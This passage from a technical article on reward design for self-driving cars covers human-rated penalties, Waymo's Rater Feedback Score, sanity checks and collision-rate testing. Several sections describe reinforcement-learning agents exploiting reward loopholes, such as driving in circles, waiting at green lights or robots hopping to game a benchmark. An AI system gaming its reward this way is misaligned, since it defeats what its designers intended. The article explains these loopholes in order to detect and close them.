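One remedy is to ask people to choose between gambles, as in the holiday lottery. The designer could offer a choice between a guaranteed hard brake and a small chance of a collision, and vary that chance until people split evenly. If they split evenly at one in 10,000, a collision is as bad as 10,000 hard brakes, so its penalty is about 22,000.

Evenly split answers also give the most precise estimates. With 100 answers, the standard error of the fitted gap is 0.2 when people split evenly, 0.33 when 90% agree, and 1.0 when 99% agree. At 99% agreement, reducing the standard error to 0.33 would take about 900 answers.

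People often struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. The designer can check for this by asking about other risks. With a penalty of 22,000, the model predicts that 25% of people will choose to brake at a risk of one in 20,000, and 90% at one in 5,000. If nearly the same share of people choose to brake at both risks, they probably aren't responding to the size of the risk, and the fitted penalty means little.

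Asking raters for scores avoids asking them about probabilities, but a scale with a fixed bottom limits how much worse they can rate a catastrophe than a minor fault. If a smooth trip scores 10, a hard brake 9 and a fatal crash 0, the crash counts as only ten times as bad as the brake. Raters who think it is a million times as bad cannot express that.

A designer can instead learn the milder penalties from people and set the collision penalty by hand. Suppose the penalties learned from people's comparisons are 2.2 for a hard brake and 3.0 for a close pass. If the designer decides that one collision is as bad as 100,000 hard brakes, the collision penalty is 220,000. The designer should then exclude trips with collisions from the fitting data, or the network may learn a second, much smaller collision penalty.

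### Waymo's scored trajectories

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses scores for a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of unusual situations, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. Together, such situations make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving.

For each recording, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. Software proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each from 0 to 10. Every trajectory starts at 10 and loses points for faults:

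| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Illegal | 2 |
| Late reaction | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficient, such as hesitating or changing lanes needlessly | 1 |

These criteria let a rater grade late detection and hard braking separately, whereas a threshold on deceleration combines them. If detecting the van late made a hard brake necessary, the rater can take off two points for the late detection and none for the braking.

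However, the standard deductions are a poor guide to severity. The deduction for a safety fault is the same as for two minor ones, so a trajectory that crashes but has no other fault would score 8, even though Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe trajectory. Raters can deduct more points when several faults occur together, and they evidently do, since many of the lowest-ranked trajectories scored below 6.

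### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Xu and colleagues use these ratings to score the trajectory that a driving system plans. They draw one rectangle around each rated trajectory's position at 3 seconds and another around its position at 5 seconds. If the car starts at 11 m/s or more, the first rectangle extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to each side, and the second extends 7.2 metres ahead and behind and 1.8 metres to each side. The rectangles shrink at lower speeds, to half that size for a car that is barely moving.

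A planned position inside a rectangle gets the rater's score, s. Outside it, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the error divided by the permitted error, either along the road or to the side, whichever ratio is larger. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) takes the best result among the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

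Suppose a rater gave a trajectory 10, and a system's plan is 6 metres further along the road than that trajectory at both 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, m is 1.5 and the score is 3.2. At 5 seconds, the plan is inside the rectangle and scores 10. If neither of the other rated trajectories gives a better result, the RFS is 6.6.

The formula does not include a collision check. If the best trajectory stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian and the plan goes 3 metres further, the plan gets the full score even though it hits the pedestrian. The score also does not depend on how the car moves between the two times, so a jerky plan can score as well as a smooth one that reaches the same points.

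The minimum of 4 removes most of the grading among unsafe trajectories. A plan scores 4 whether it follows a trajectory rated 0 or one rated 3. A plan far from all three trajectories also scores 4, whether it is dangerous or just something the rater didn't consider. A minimum makes sense for a plan unlike any the rater scored, but not for one that follows a trajectory the rater judged unsafe.

This matters when developers train on the score. Suppose a car meets many scenes that look alike, and holding speed causes a collision in a few of them. Braking scores 10 in the dangerous scenes and 9 in the harmless ones, where it is unnecessary. Holding speed scores 10 in the harmless scenes and 4 in the dangerous ones. A policy that maximises its average score will hold speed unless more than one scene in seven is dangerous. Without the minimum score, a collision could score 0, but the threshold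 would only fall to one in eleven.

### Results on Waymo's dataset

Poutine, a driving system from 2025, used RFS as its reward in reinforcement learning. Another system, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the path that the recorded car took. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved Poutine more than AutoVLA, and attribute this to Poutine's reward matching the test. This is good evidence that systems can learn from RFS, but they could learn from almost any score, including a badly designed one.

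The table gives results on Waymo's hidden test scenes. The distance error is the average distance from the recorded path over five seconds.

| System | RFS | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m |
| GGDriver | 8.11 | 2.68 m |

*FROST-Drive* (2026) describes a system trained on a loss function built from RFS. The system scored well above AutoVLA, although it strayed further from the recorded path. It may have found other good ways to drive, which RFS is meant to allow, or it may have learned to use the generous rectangles. We can't tell which from these averages.

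Progress since 2025 has been modest. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 8.11 with *GGDriver*, which processes each candidate trajectory using the parts of the camera images along its path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 for a system that adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its plan.

An average can't show how often these systems plan something unsafe. An RFS of 8.1 could mean that every plan scores about 8, or that 68% score 10 and 32% score the minimum of 4. A developer concerned about collisions would need the distribution of scores, and would still have to inspect the plans that scored 4 to separate dangerous ones from unfamiliar ones.

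Xu and colleagues tested RFS by improving a simple model in three steps that they expected to help, such as giving it more camera views. The score rose after each step, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. This shows that RFS can detect expected improvements, but not that people would prefer how higher-scoring systems drive.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) use a similar score that includes crashes explicitly. They set the values by hand: 10 for driving like an expert, 7 for the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the route instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for crashing. Discomfort can lower the first three scores by up to two points.

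| Planned trajectory | RFS | Wagner and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same points as the best reference, but less smoothly | No deduction | Up to 2 points off |
| Matches a reference that crashes | The rater's score, but at least 4 | 0 |
| Matches no reference | 4 | 3.5, less any comfort deduction |

Each scene has only three references, so a crash that resembles none of them can still score 3.5. The scale also gives only one more point for leaving the road than for crashing, which is no more than it deducts for a jerky ride. Waymo's raters can handle the choice between leaving the road and crashing better, because they can give a high score to a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash.

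### When people disagree

Most of Waymo's scores need only one rater's judgement of a trajectory, but the Bradley–Terry model depends on how often people disagree. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) had several annotators choose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. Chang and colleagues report that their rules matched about 81% of the group's preferences, and that the median annotator agreed with the group about 84% of the time.

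That 84% could come from very different patterns of answers. People might agree 84% of the time on every pair, which gives a gap of about 1.7 for each pair. Or they might agree unanimously on 68% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, which gives a gap of zero for the evenly split pairs and sets no upper limit on the gap for the others. A designer therefore needs the answers for each pair, not only the overall rate.

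Some disagreement also depends on the scene. Chang and colleagues raised their rulebook's agreement with people's answers to about 86% by choosing a separate priority order for each scenario. Part of that gain may come from fitting the order to chance variation in the answers, but the result suggests that a single set of weights won't match people's judgement in every scenario.

*DriveJudge* (2026) removes ambiguous pairs from an earlier dataset, such as one in which a car either creeps forward or stays still and both options are reasonable. Forcing a choice there adds noise, especially if only one person answers. But an even split among many people shows that the two options are about equally good, which a designer needs to know to set an exchange rate. Keeping only the clear choices would make the fitted gaps too large. Letting people answer "about equal" would reduce the noise without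 losing the information about which options are close.

The earlier dataset, from *DriveCritic* (2025), focuses on scenes where people's choices often differ from a rule-based score. For instance, a human driver may slow down for a good reason and lose points for progress, while a faster trajectory scores higher but isn't necessarily better. People's answers about such pairs are more useful because the designer learns little from asking about a trip that a formula already scores correctly.

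### Labels for emergency braking

A developer training on recorded drives needs a reward for every moment, and scoring each one by hand would take a long time. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) use a formula to generate these rewards automatically for a car approaching a crossing where other vehicles may hide pedestrians. They call the rewards human-aligned because the formula reflects what careful drivers look out for, but they wrote it themselves instead of fitting it to people's judgements.

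The formula combines a binary label with graded penalties. Software marks each camera image as safe or unsafe by adding up three warning signs: a pedestrian on the road, a partly hidden crossing, and a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared. The reward is then

- in an unsafe image: −ζv²/(d + ε) − ξ(Δv)², with a further penalty of η for a collision
- in a safe image: μv − ξ(Δv)²

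Here v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the pedestrian and Δv is its change in speed over one step. The constants ζ, η, ξ and μ set the weights, and ε prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, the term v²/d is twice the deceleration needed to stop in time, which is the measure of late braking described earlier. The comfort penalty applies in both cases, so its weight has to be small enough that the car still brakes hard in an emergency.

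If the software wrongly labels an image as safe while someone is crossing, the car avoids the penalty and earns more reward the faster it drives towards them.

To see how often this might happen, Asodia and colleagues compared the software's labels with those of one human annotator on 1,315 images from real drives.

| | Software: unsafe | Software: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: unsafe (318) | 92 | 226 |
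| Annotator: safe (997) | 235 | 762 |

The software marked 29% of the annotator's unsafe images as unsafe, but also 24% of the safe ones, so its labels were a poor guide to the annotator's. It agreed with the annotator on 65% of the images, whereas marking every image as safe would have given 76% agreement. Yet the rewards calculated from the two sets of labels had similar distributions, with medians near 0.5, so comparing the distributions alone would not have revealed the problem.

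In one image, the annotator missed a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the software detected. In another, the software marked a clearly visible pedestrian as safe, perhaps because it checks for plain road and there were road markings under their feet. Asodia and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive because it used only one annotator and little data.

They also trained policies on 22,101 moments recorded in CARLA, using three algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset without further driving. They compared their rewards with two alternatives. One gave zero reward to half the runs and used the simulator's rewards for the rest. The other asked a vision-language model to score each moment from −1 to 1. The table gives the results of 100 test runs for each combination of algorithm and reward, in a scene with many pedestrians and a van hiding the crossing. A timeout means the car took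 too long to reach its destination.

| Algorithm | Asodia and colleagues' rewards | Half the runs at zero | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 3 collisions, 6 timeouts | 0 collisions, 11 timeouts | 6 collisions, 17 timeouts |
| CQL | 0 collisions, 58 timeouts | 1 collision, 61 timeouts | 3 collisions, 40 timeouts |
| BPPO | 9 collisions, 0 timeouts | 11 collisions, 0 timeouts | 40 collisions, 2 timeouts |

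The first two sets of rewards gave similar results, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The vision-language model's rewards did much worse with BPPO but led to the most completed runs with CQL. Its scores for dangerous moments clustered around a few values, such as −0.5 and −0.95, so they worked more like a handful of labels than a continuous scale. Producing the model's scores took about 60 hours, compared with half an hour for each of the other methods.

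The algorithm mattered at least as much as the rewards. With the same rewards, CQL timed out in more than half its runs without a collision, while BPPO never timed out but collided in 9% of its runs. A developer might conclude from the BPPO results alone that the collision penalty was too small, or from the CQL results alone that it was too large.

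## Checking a reward function before it is used

A developer can check binary labels one case at a time. If a label marks a scraped kerb as safe, a reviewer can find the mistake in recordings and correct it without affecting any other case. A graded function can rank every pair of events correctly and still make a car drive dangerously if the ratios between its penalties are wrong. Beside the crowded pavement, the car took the risk even though the lenient function ranked all three outcomes correctly.

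### How much there is to check

Labeling n kinds of event as acceptable or unacceptable takes n decisions. A graded function also involves ranking every pair of kinds, or n(n − 1)/2 orderings. Its penalties have n − 1 independent ratios, since multiplying them all by the same factor changes nothing.

| Kinds of event | Labels | Orderings | Independent ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
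| 19 (as many as the rules in *ScenicRules*) | 19 | 171 | 18 |

Checking the orderings takes less work than it appears from the table. If the designer's preferences are consistent, the designer only needs to sort the events by penalty and check each one against the next.

The ratios between penalties are harder to check because their effect depends on how often each event occurs. Suppose a designer intends a penalty of 1 point for a hard brake but writes 2. If a car brakes hard 5 times per 1,000 km on a motorway and 500 times in a city, the mistake adds 5 points per 1,000 km on the motorway and 500 in the city. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and happens once per 100,000 km, the collision penalty averages 100 points per 1,000 km. The mistake is therefore minor on the motorway, but in the city it is larger than the average collision penalty. A developer who tested only on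 motorways would probably miss it.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One of the eight sanity checks from Knox and colleagues can be done with arithmetic, without training an agent. The developer picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the other trajectory.

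Knox and colleagues tested reward functions for driving by comparing a crash halfway through a trip with staying parked. Seven of nine published reward functions failed. Even this simple test requires a full description of the task, including what ends a run and how long a time step lasts. Only one of the ten papers they studied closely gave a full description, so they had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

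The same test can be applied to CaRL, the progress-based reward from 2025. The calculation here uses the CaRL paper's formula and the scale in its appendix, but doesn't appear in the paper. The car earns 1 point for each per cent of the route, up to 100, and loses 1 point for a collision. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, or slightly less if soft penalties apply. A parked car earns nothing, and after 90 seconds the run ends without a penalty. Crashing halfway scores about 49 points more than staying parked.

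Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small to get beginners driving. With a penalty of 1, a car that crashes scores higher than a parked one if it first covers more than 1% of the route, or 10 metres on their 1 km training routes. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to pass the test, and a beginner that crashed after 100 metres would then score below −40.

Although CaRL fails the test, training with it still favours finishing the route safely, because a car that crashes halfway loses the other 50 points. The flaw matters when the car can choose whether to drive. For example, a robotaxi that used this reward to decide whether to set out in thick fog would go even if it was certain to crash halfway.

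The version of CaRL for nuPlan passes the test. Its survival bonus adds up to 60 points over a full scene, and progress earns up to 40 more. A car that stands still without being hit earns 60, while one that crashes halfway through both the scene and the route earns about 50. But a car that crashes this way in nearly four out of five scenes and drives perfectly in the rest scores as well on average as one that stands still. Knox and colleagues also calculate indifference points because a reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still imply an absurd risk tolerance.

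A developer can keep a list of trajectory pairs and rerun the comparisons whenever a weight changes, as programmers rerun automated tests after changing code. The most useful pairs differ in only one respect. For instance, comparing two unavoidable crashes, one with hard braking and one without, would expose the flaw in the rank-preserving reward of Veer and colleagues, which scores the crash without braking higher.

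### Editing out the fault

A list of pairs only reveals faults that somebody thought of. A loophole is a way to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes starts from observed bad behaviour, perhaps from a short trial run. The developer edits a trajectory as little as possible to remove the fault, then compares the returns before and after. If the return falls, the reward probably encourages the fault.

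A well-known loophole is driving in circles. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the next waypoint and loses nothing for moving away. If each lap of a roundabout takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, cutting one lap from a recording of the drive lowers the return by 20 points. The designer can close the loophole by deducting 1 point for each metre the car moves away, so that a full lap earns nothing.

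If the edit leaves the return unchanged, the fault does not affect the reward, and the designer may have left out a harm. If the return rises, the reward function already penalizes the fault, so the problem may be in the training.

The edited trip should be one that the car could have driven. Otherwise the test can miss a loophole such as waiting at green lights under Roach's reward. In a simplified version, the car earns 1 point for each step at its desired speed. It waits through 100 steps of green, earning nothing, and then earns 600 points during 600 steps of red, when its desired speed is zero. If the developer edits the recording so that the car drives perfectly for all 700 steps, the return rises to 700 and the test finds no loophole. But a half-trained car that averages 0.8 points per step while moving would earn only 560 by driving for all 700 steps, so it does better by waiting.

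Binary labels can have loopholes as well. A camera-based check might label a block as in the bin when it is behind it, and a robot could learn to put blocks behind the bin. The developer can look for such mistakes among the runs marked as successes, without calculating any returns.

### Measuring agreement with a person

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarises many comparisons in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, based it on Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or just some of the pairs, and the developer calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is

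σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

If a person ranks the smooth arrival first, the arrival with one hard brake second and the collision last, graded penalties of 0, −1 and −100 match that ranking and score 1. The label "collision = failure" ties the two arrivals but orders the other two pairs correctly, so it scores 2/√6, or about 0.82. The label "any violation = failure" gets the same score because it also has one tie, between the hard brake and the collision. The coefficient shows that both labels lose information, but not that the second is more dangerous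 when a van pulls out.

The coefficient can also cover policies with uncertain outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the function ranks the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

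Without the gamble, the coefficient would have been 1. Comparing guaranteed outcomes tests only their order, whereas a gamble also tests the ratios. But each gamble tests only one limit. In this example, any crash penalty above 90 puts the gamble below staying parked, so penalties of 100 and 100,000 both score 1. To check that a car would refuse a one-in-a-million risk, the developer has to include a gamble with that risk.

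A high score can also hide a dangerous mistake, because every pair counts equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and a function that puts one pair in the wrong order scores 0.97, even if it ranks a crash above staying parked. Developers should look at the individual disagreements as well as the score.

The coefficient doesn't require a known correct reward function to compare against. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change it, provided the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. A developer can therefore score a shaped reward directly, but shouldn't compare a trip that starts on a motorway with one that starts in a car park.

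The trajectories need to be varied, because a set drawn from calm traffic doesn't test how the reward function scores emergencies. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs with agents partly trained on different reward functions. They found that scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200 in a very simple simulated world, but driving would probably need many more than 12.

### Does the coefficient help designers?

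That simple world, called Hungry-Thirsty, is a grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and when thirsty it can't eat until it drinks. Its goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for this task. To stand in for an expert's preferences, the researchers ranked 12 trajectories by the task's own measure of success and showed participants the ranking. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function outperformed those trained on the other.

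| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. They took less time on average with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Real experts would also be less consistent than a ranking calculated from the task's own measure.

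Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the harder job of setting reward weights instead of choosing between finished functions. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of clips, with the clip that one author preferred marked in each pair. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

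The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and tested 125 landings. Agents touched the landing pad with at least one leg in 63% of landings when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the designer had not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The group without the coefficient had a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that measures variation between its five members, one member's reward must have worked nearly always and the other four almost never. One more successful designer in that group would have greatly reduced the difference.

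Participants with the coefficient also reported a lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers therefore developed a version called Soft-TAC that a computer can maximise directly. For each pair, it replaces the verdict of right or wrong with

y · tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The constant α controls how quickly the score levels off as the gap between the returns grows. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, reward functions trained this way did at least as well as ones trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method.

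Soft-TAC doesn't solve the problem of penalty sizes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that when α is very large and the answers contain no errors, every reward function that ranks all the pairs correctly is equally good. A collision penalty of 5 may therefore do as well as one of 5,000 if the pairs contain no gambles. After a developer trains on the coefficient, a high score on the same pairs is no longer independent evidence, so the final check needs new pairs.

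### Tuning by trial and error

Reward designers outside driving also tune rewards by training a system, watching what it does and changing the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. This process can remove obvious loopholes, and Knox and colleagues suggest that it may explain why they saw no blatantly catastrophic ones in published driving rewards.

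A designer risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm instead of the task. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it does better than another function with the algorithm and settings used during design, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To see how common this is, they used Hungry-Thirsty, where a reward function needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They allowed nine values for each number and removed functions that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196. They trained agents on these functions with different learning rates, discount factors and algorithms, and for each setup they ranked the functions by how well the agents did the actual task. The rankings were largely uncorrelated, so a function that worked well in one setup could easily work badly in another.

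Jaeger and colleagues found something similar in driving. Cars trained on Roach's reward had an average driving score of 22 with the original training settings. When the researchers changed only the learning rate and its schedule, the score fell to 2. With a full set of standard settings developed for Atari games, it rose to 33. A designer who had seen only the score of 2 might have changed the reward, when the training settings were the cause.

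Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty. Of these experts, 68% overfit their reward functions. More seriously, 53% wrote a function whose best policy was not the one they wanted, so even a perfect learner would have learned the wrong behavior.

This was partly because the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while a learner adds up rewards over time. For example, a designer might give a car 1 point for each second of smooth driving and 0.9 for each second of waiting safely at the roadside. This correctly ranks driving above waiting. But if the run ends on arrival, a one-minute trip earns 60 points, while waiting for 100 seconds earns 90. Comparing the total rewards of whole runs would reveal this mistake before training.

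A success label has no ratios to tune, so it leaves less room for overfitting. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, designers can give 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Algorithms can often learn from this reward, though many learn faster with extra hints.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer can use it to tune shaping rewards that are kept separate from the real goal, because shaping is part of the learning method. A designer can also change the reward itself after watching the car and learning something about what they want, such as that comfort doesn't matter in an empty robotaxi. Knox and colleagues don't accept raising a penalty just because one algorithm learns faster with it.

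### Designing for one environment at a time

Adjusting a reward function by trial and error is especially frustrating when a change that fixes a car's behaviour on one street breaks it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward function for each environment and then combined the results.

Their method treats each function as evidence about the designer's true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a function if the behaviour it produces scores well under the true reward. For a possible set of true weights θ, the probability of a designer writing the weights w in environment M is

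P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; θ))

Here ξ is the best trajectory under w in that environment, R(ξ; θ) is its score under θ, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across environments shows which true weights best fit all the evidence. On a street without pedestrians, changing the pedestrian weight doesn't change the trajectory, so the value the designer chose there doesn't affect the final pedestrian weight.

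Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward function for each environment with writing one function for all environments. They tested 30 people on a grid navigation task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, which had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Designing the functions separately took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, it also reduced the gap between the resulting behaviour's score and the best possible score by 69.8%.

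The advantage was greatest when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. When every environment contained all the features, both approaches did about equally well, because designers had to balance every weight each time. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The participants also had an easier job than a real designer, because the researchers showed them the trajectory their reward should produce.

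Separate design still depends on choosing the right environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the next test environment for the designer. The paper reports that, in tests with a simulated designer, this method led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or using a rule of thumb to pick difficult ones. In one useful environment, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, the reward function under test made the car crash, which a developer who looked only at busy junctions would have missed.

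### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now run much of the trial-and-error loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward function as code, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Code that runs without errors can still be a poor reward function. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions that all ran without errors, but the success rates they led to ranged from 0% to 89%.

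Training with every candidate reward function takes a lot of compute, so some methods screen the candidates first. CARD, for example, stores trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures. In effect, it uses a binary label, success or failure, to check a graded function. This can catch a function that ranks a crash above an arrival, but it can't test how the function ranks two successful trips, one smooth and one full of hard braking.

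More elaborate methods don't reliably do better. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped, and those four were fairly simple, such as summarising the feedback given to the model and keeping the best version of a policy from its training run.

The benchmark scores used to judge these rewards can also be wrong, which is a bigger concern. Two of the paper's authors watched the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and how natural its movement looked. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, which earned comparable rewards on the walking and crawling tasks. The study had only two raters, but the scripts alone show that the benchmark's reward has loopholes.

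In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a person or model comparing clips could easily rank this run above a gentler one. A developer could find the fault by lowering the recorded force to a safe level and recalculating the return. If the return doesn't rise, the reward function doesn't penalize the excessive force.

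## Testing the trained system against graded and binary criteria

A car trained on a carefully checked reward function can still drive badly, because training may stop well short of the best policy and no simulator matches real traffic exactly. The developer has to test the car itself, using either a binary criterion or a graded one. The obvious binary criterion is whether the car collides with anything. The developer doesn't have to set penalty sizes to use it, but collisions are so rare that the test takes an enormous amount of driving.

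### How far a car has to drive without a collision

Suppose a car averages λ collisions per kilometre, and each collision is independent of the others. The probability of driving n kilometres without a collision is then e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a tester sets this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

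If a car drives n kilometres without a collision, then by the rule of three its collision rate is at most about 3/n per kilometre, with 95% confidence. A car with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a collision.

Showing that a car has fewer than one collision per million kilometres takes 3 million collision-free kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 400 km a day would cover that in 75 days. If the limit is one death per 100 million kilometres, the same fleet would have to drive for about 20 years without a death.

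A single collision during testing raises the distance needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million kilometres, and even very safe cars will often have one. A car that averages one collision per 2 million kilometres is twice as safe as the limit requires, but has a 78% chance of at least one collision in 3 million kilometres. For a car ten times as safe as the limit requires, the chance is still 26%.

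The record also applies only to the software that produced it. After an update, the developer has to start counting again or find another argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### How soon a rate of hard braking can be estimated

Hard braking is common enough to measure quickly. The uncertainty in a rate depends mainly on how many events are counted, and 100 events give the rate to within about 20% either way with 95% confidence. A car has to drive farther to produce 100 events when they are rarer.

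*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) gives rates of hard braking and police-reported crashes for human drivers in California and Virginia. The distances in the table follow from those rates.

| Road | Crashes per million miles | Hard brakes per million miles | Miles for 100 crashes | Miles for 100 hard brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads, California | 7.54 | 30,000 | 13 million | 3,300 |
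| Controlled-access highways, California | 5.07 | 3,000 | 20 million | 33,000 |
| Controlled-access highways, Virginia | 2.11 | 3,000 | 47 million | 33,000 |

On California's local roads, a single test car that braked hard as often as these human drivers would do so 100 times in about two weeks. The fleet of 100 cars would take about a year and a half to have 100 crashes, and longer if it were safer than the human drivers.

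Within days, a developer can compare how often two versions of the software brake hard. This comparison is enough to rate comfort, but it is useful for rating safety only if a version that brakes hard less often also crashes less often.

### Does hard braking predict crashes?

Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. They took hard-braking events from cars connected to Android Auto and matched them to ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments. Segments with hard braking outnumbered segments with crashes 18 to 1, so hard braking gives some information about roads with no recorded crashes.

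Their statistical model has roughly the form

log(crash rate) = β₀ + β · log(hard-braking rate) + terms for road type, lanes, ramps and bends

The coefficient β measures how strongly the rates of hard braking and crashes are associated on otherwise similar roads, and was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as much hard braking is associated with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and about 5% more in California.

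The California figure doesn't support Li and colleagues' description of the relationship as strong in both states. It is statistically significant, but with about 100,000 segments, even a very small effect can be. In the same California model, a ramp on the segment multiplies the crash rate by about 3.5, so knowing whether a segment has a ramp is far more informative about its crash rate than knowing how often people brake hard there.

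The coefficients may understate how well hard braking alone predicts crashes. Ramps are one reason drivers brake hard, and the model estimates the effect of ramps separately. At one site the researchers examined, two ramps about 100 metres apart force fast traffic to cross between freeways. Drivers there brake hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, and there were over 80 crashes in ten years. The hard-braking data also came from a single recent month, so the counts on quiet roads are noisy, which tends to weaken any measured link between hard braking and crashes.

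*Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022), an earlier paper from Google Research and Virginia Tech, also reports a strong correlation between crashes and hard braking detected from the motion sensors in drivers' phones.

Researchers have long used near misses as a warning sign. According to Li and colleagues, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines in the 1980s for observers who counted conflicts between road users by eye. Later researchers measured time to collision with fixed cameras and sensors, or used near-crashes recorded in ordinary people's cars to study distraction, fatigue and teenage driving. Researchers still debate when such events can stand in for crashes. One proposal requires that the two have similar causes and that places or drivers with more near misses also have more crashes.

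The Google data are relevant only to the second condition, and only for places. A road where everyone brakes hard may be dangerous because of its layout, but a car that brakes hard more often than others on that road isn't necessarily more dangerous. If ten vehicles cut in front of each of two cars at the freeway site, one car might brake hard all ten times and hit nothing, while the other brakes hard only eight times and hits the remaining two vehicles.

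### After training against hard braking

The link between hard braking and crashes is least reliable for a car trained to avoid hard braking. Such a car may learn to notice hazards sooner, which also prevents crashes, or to skip necessary stops, which causes them.

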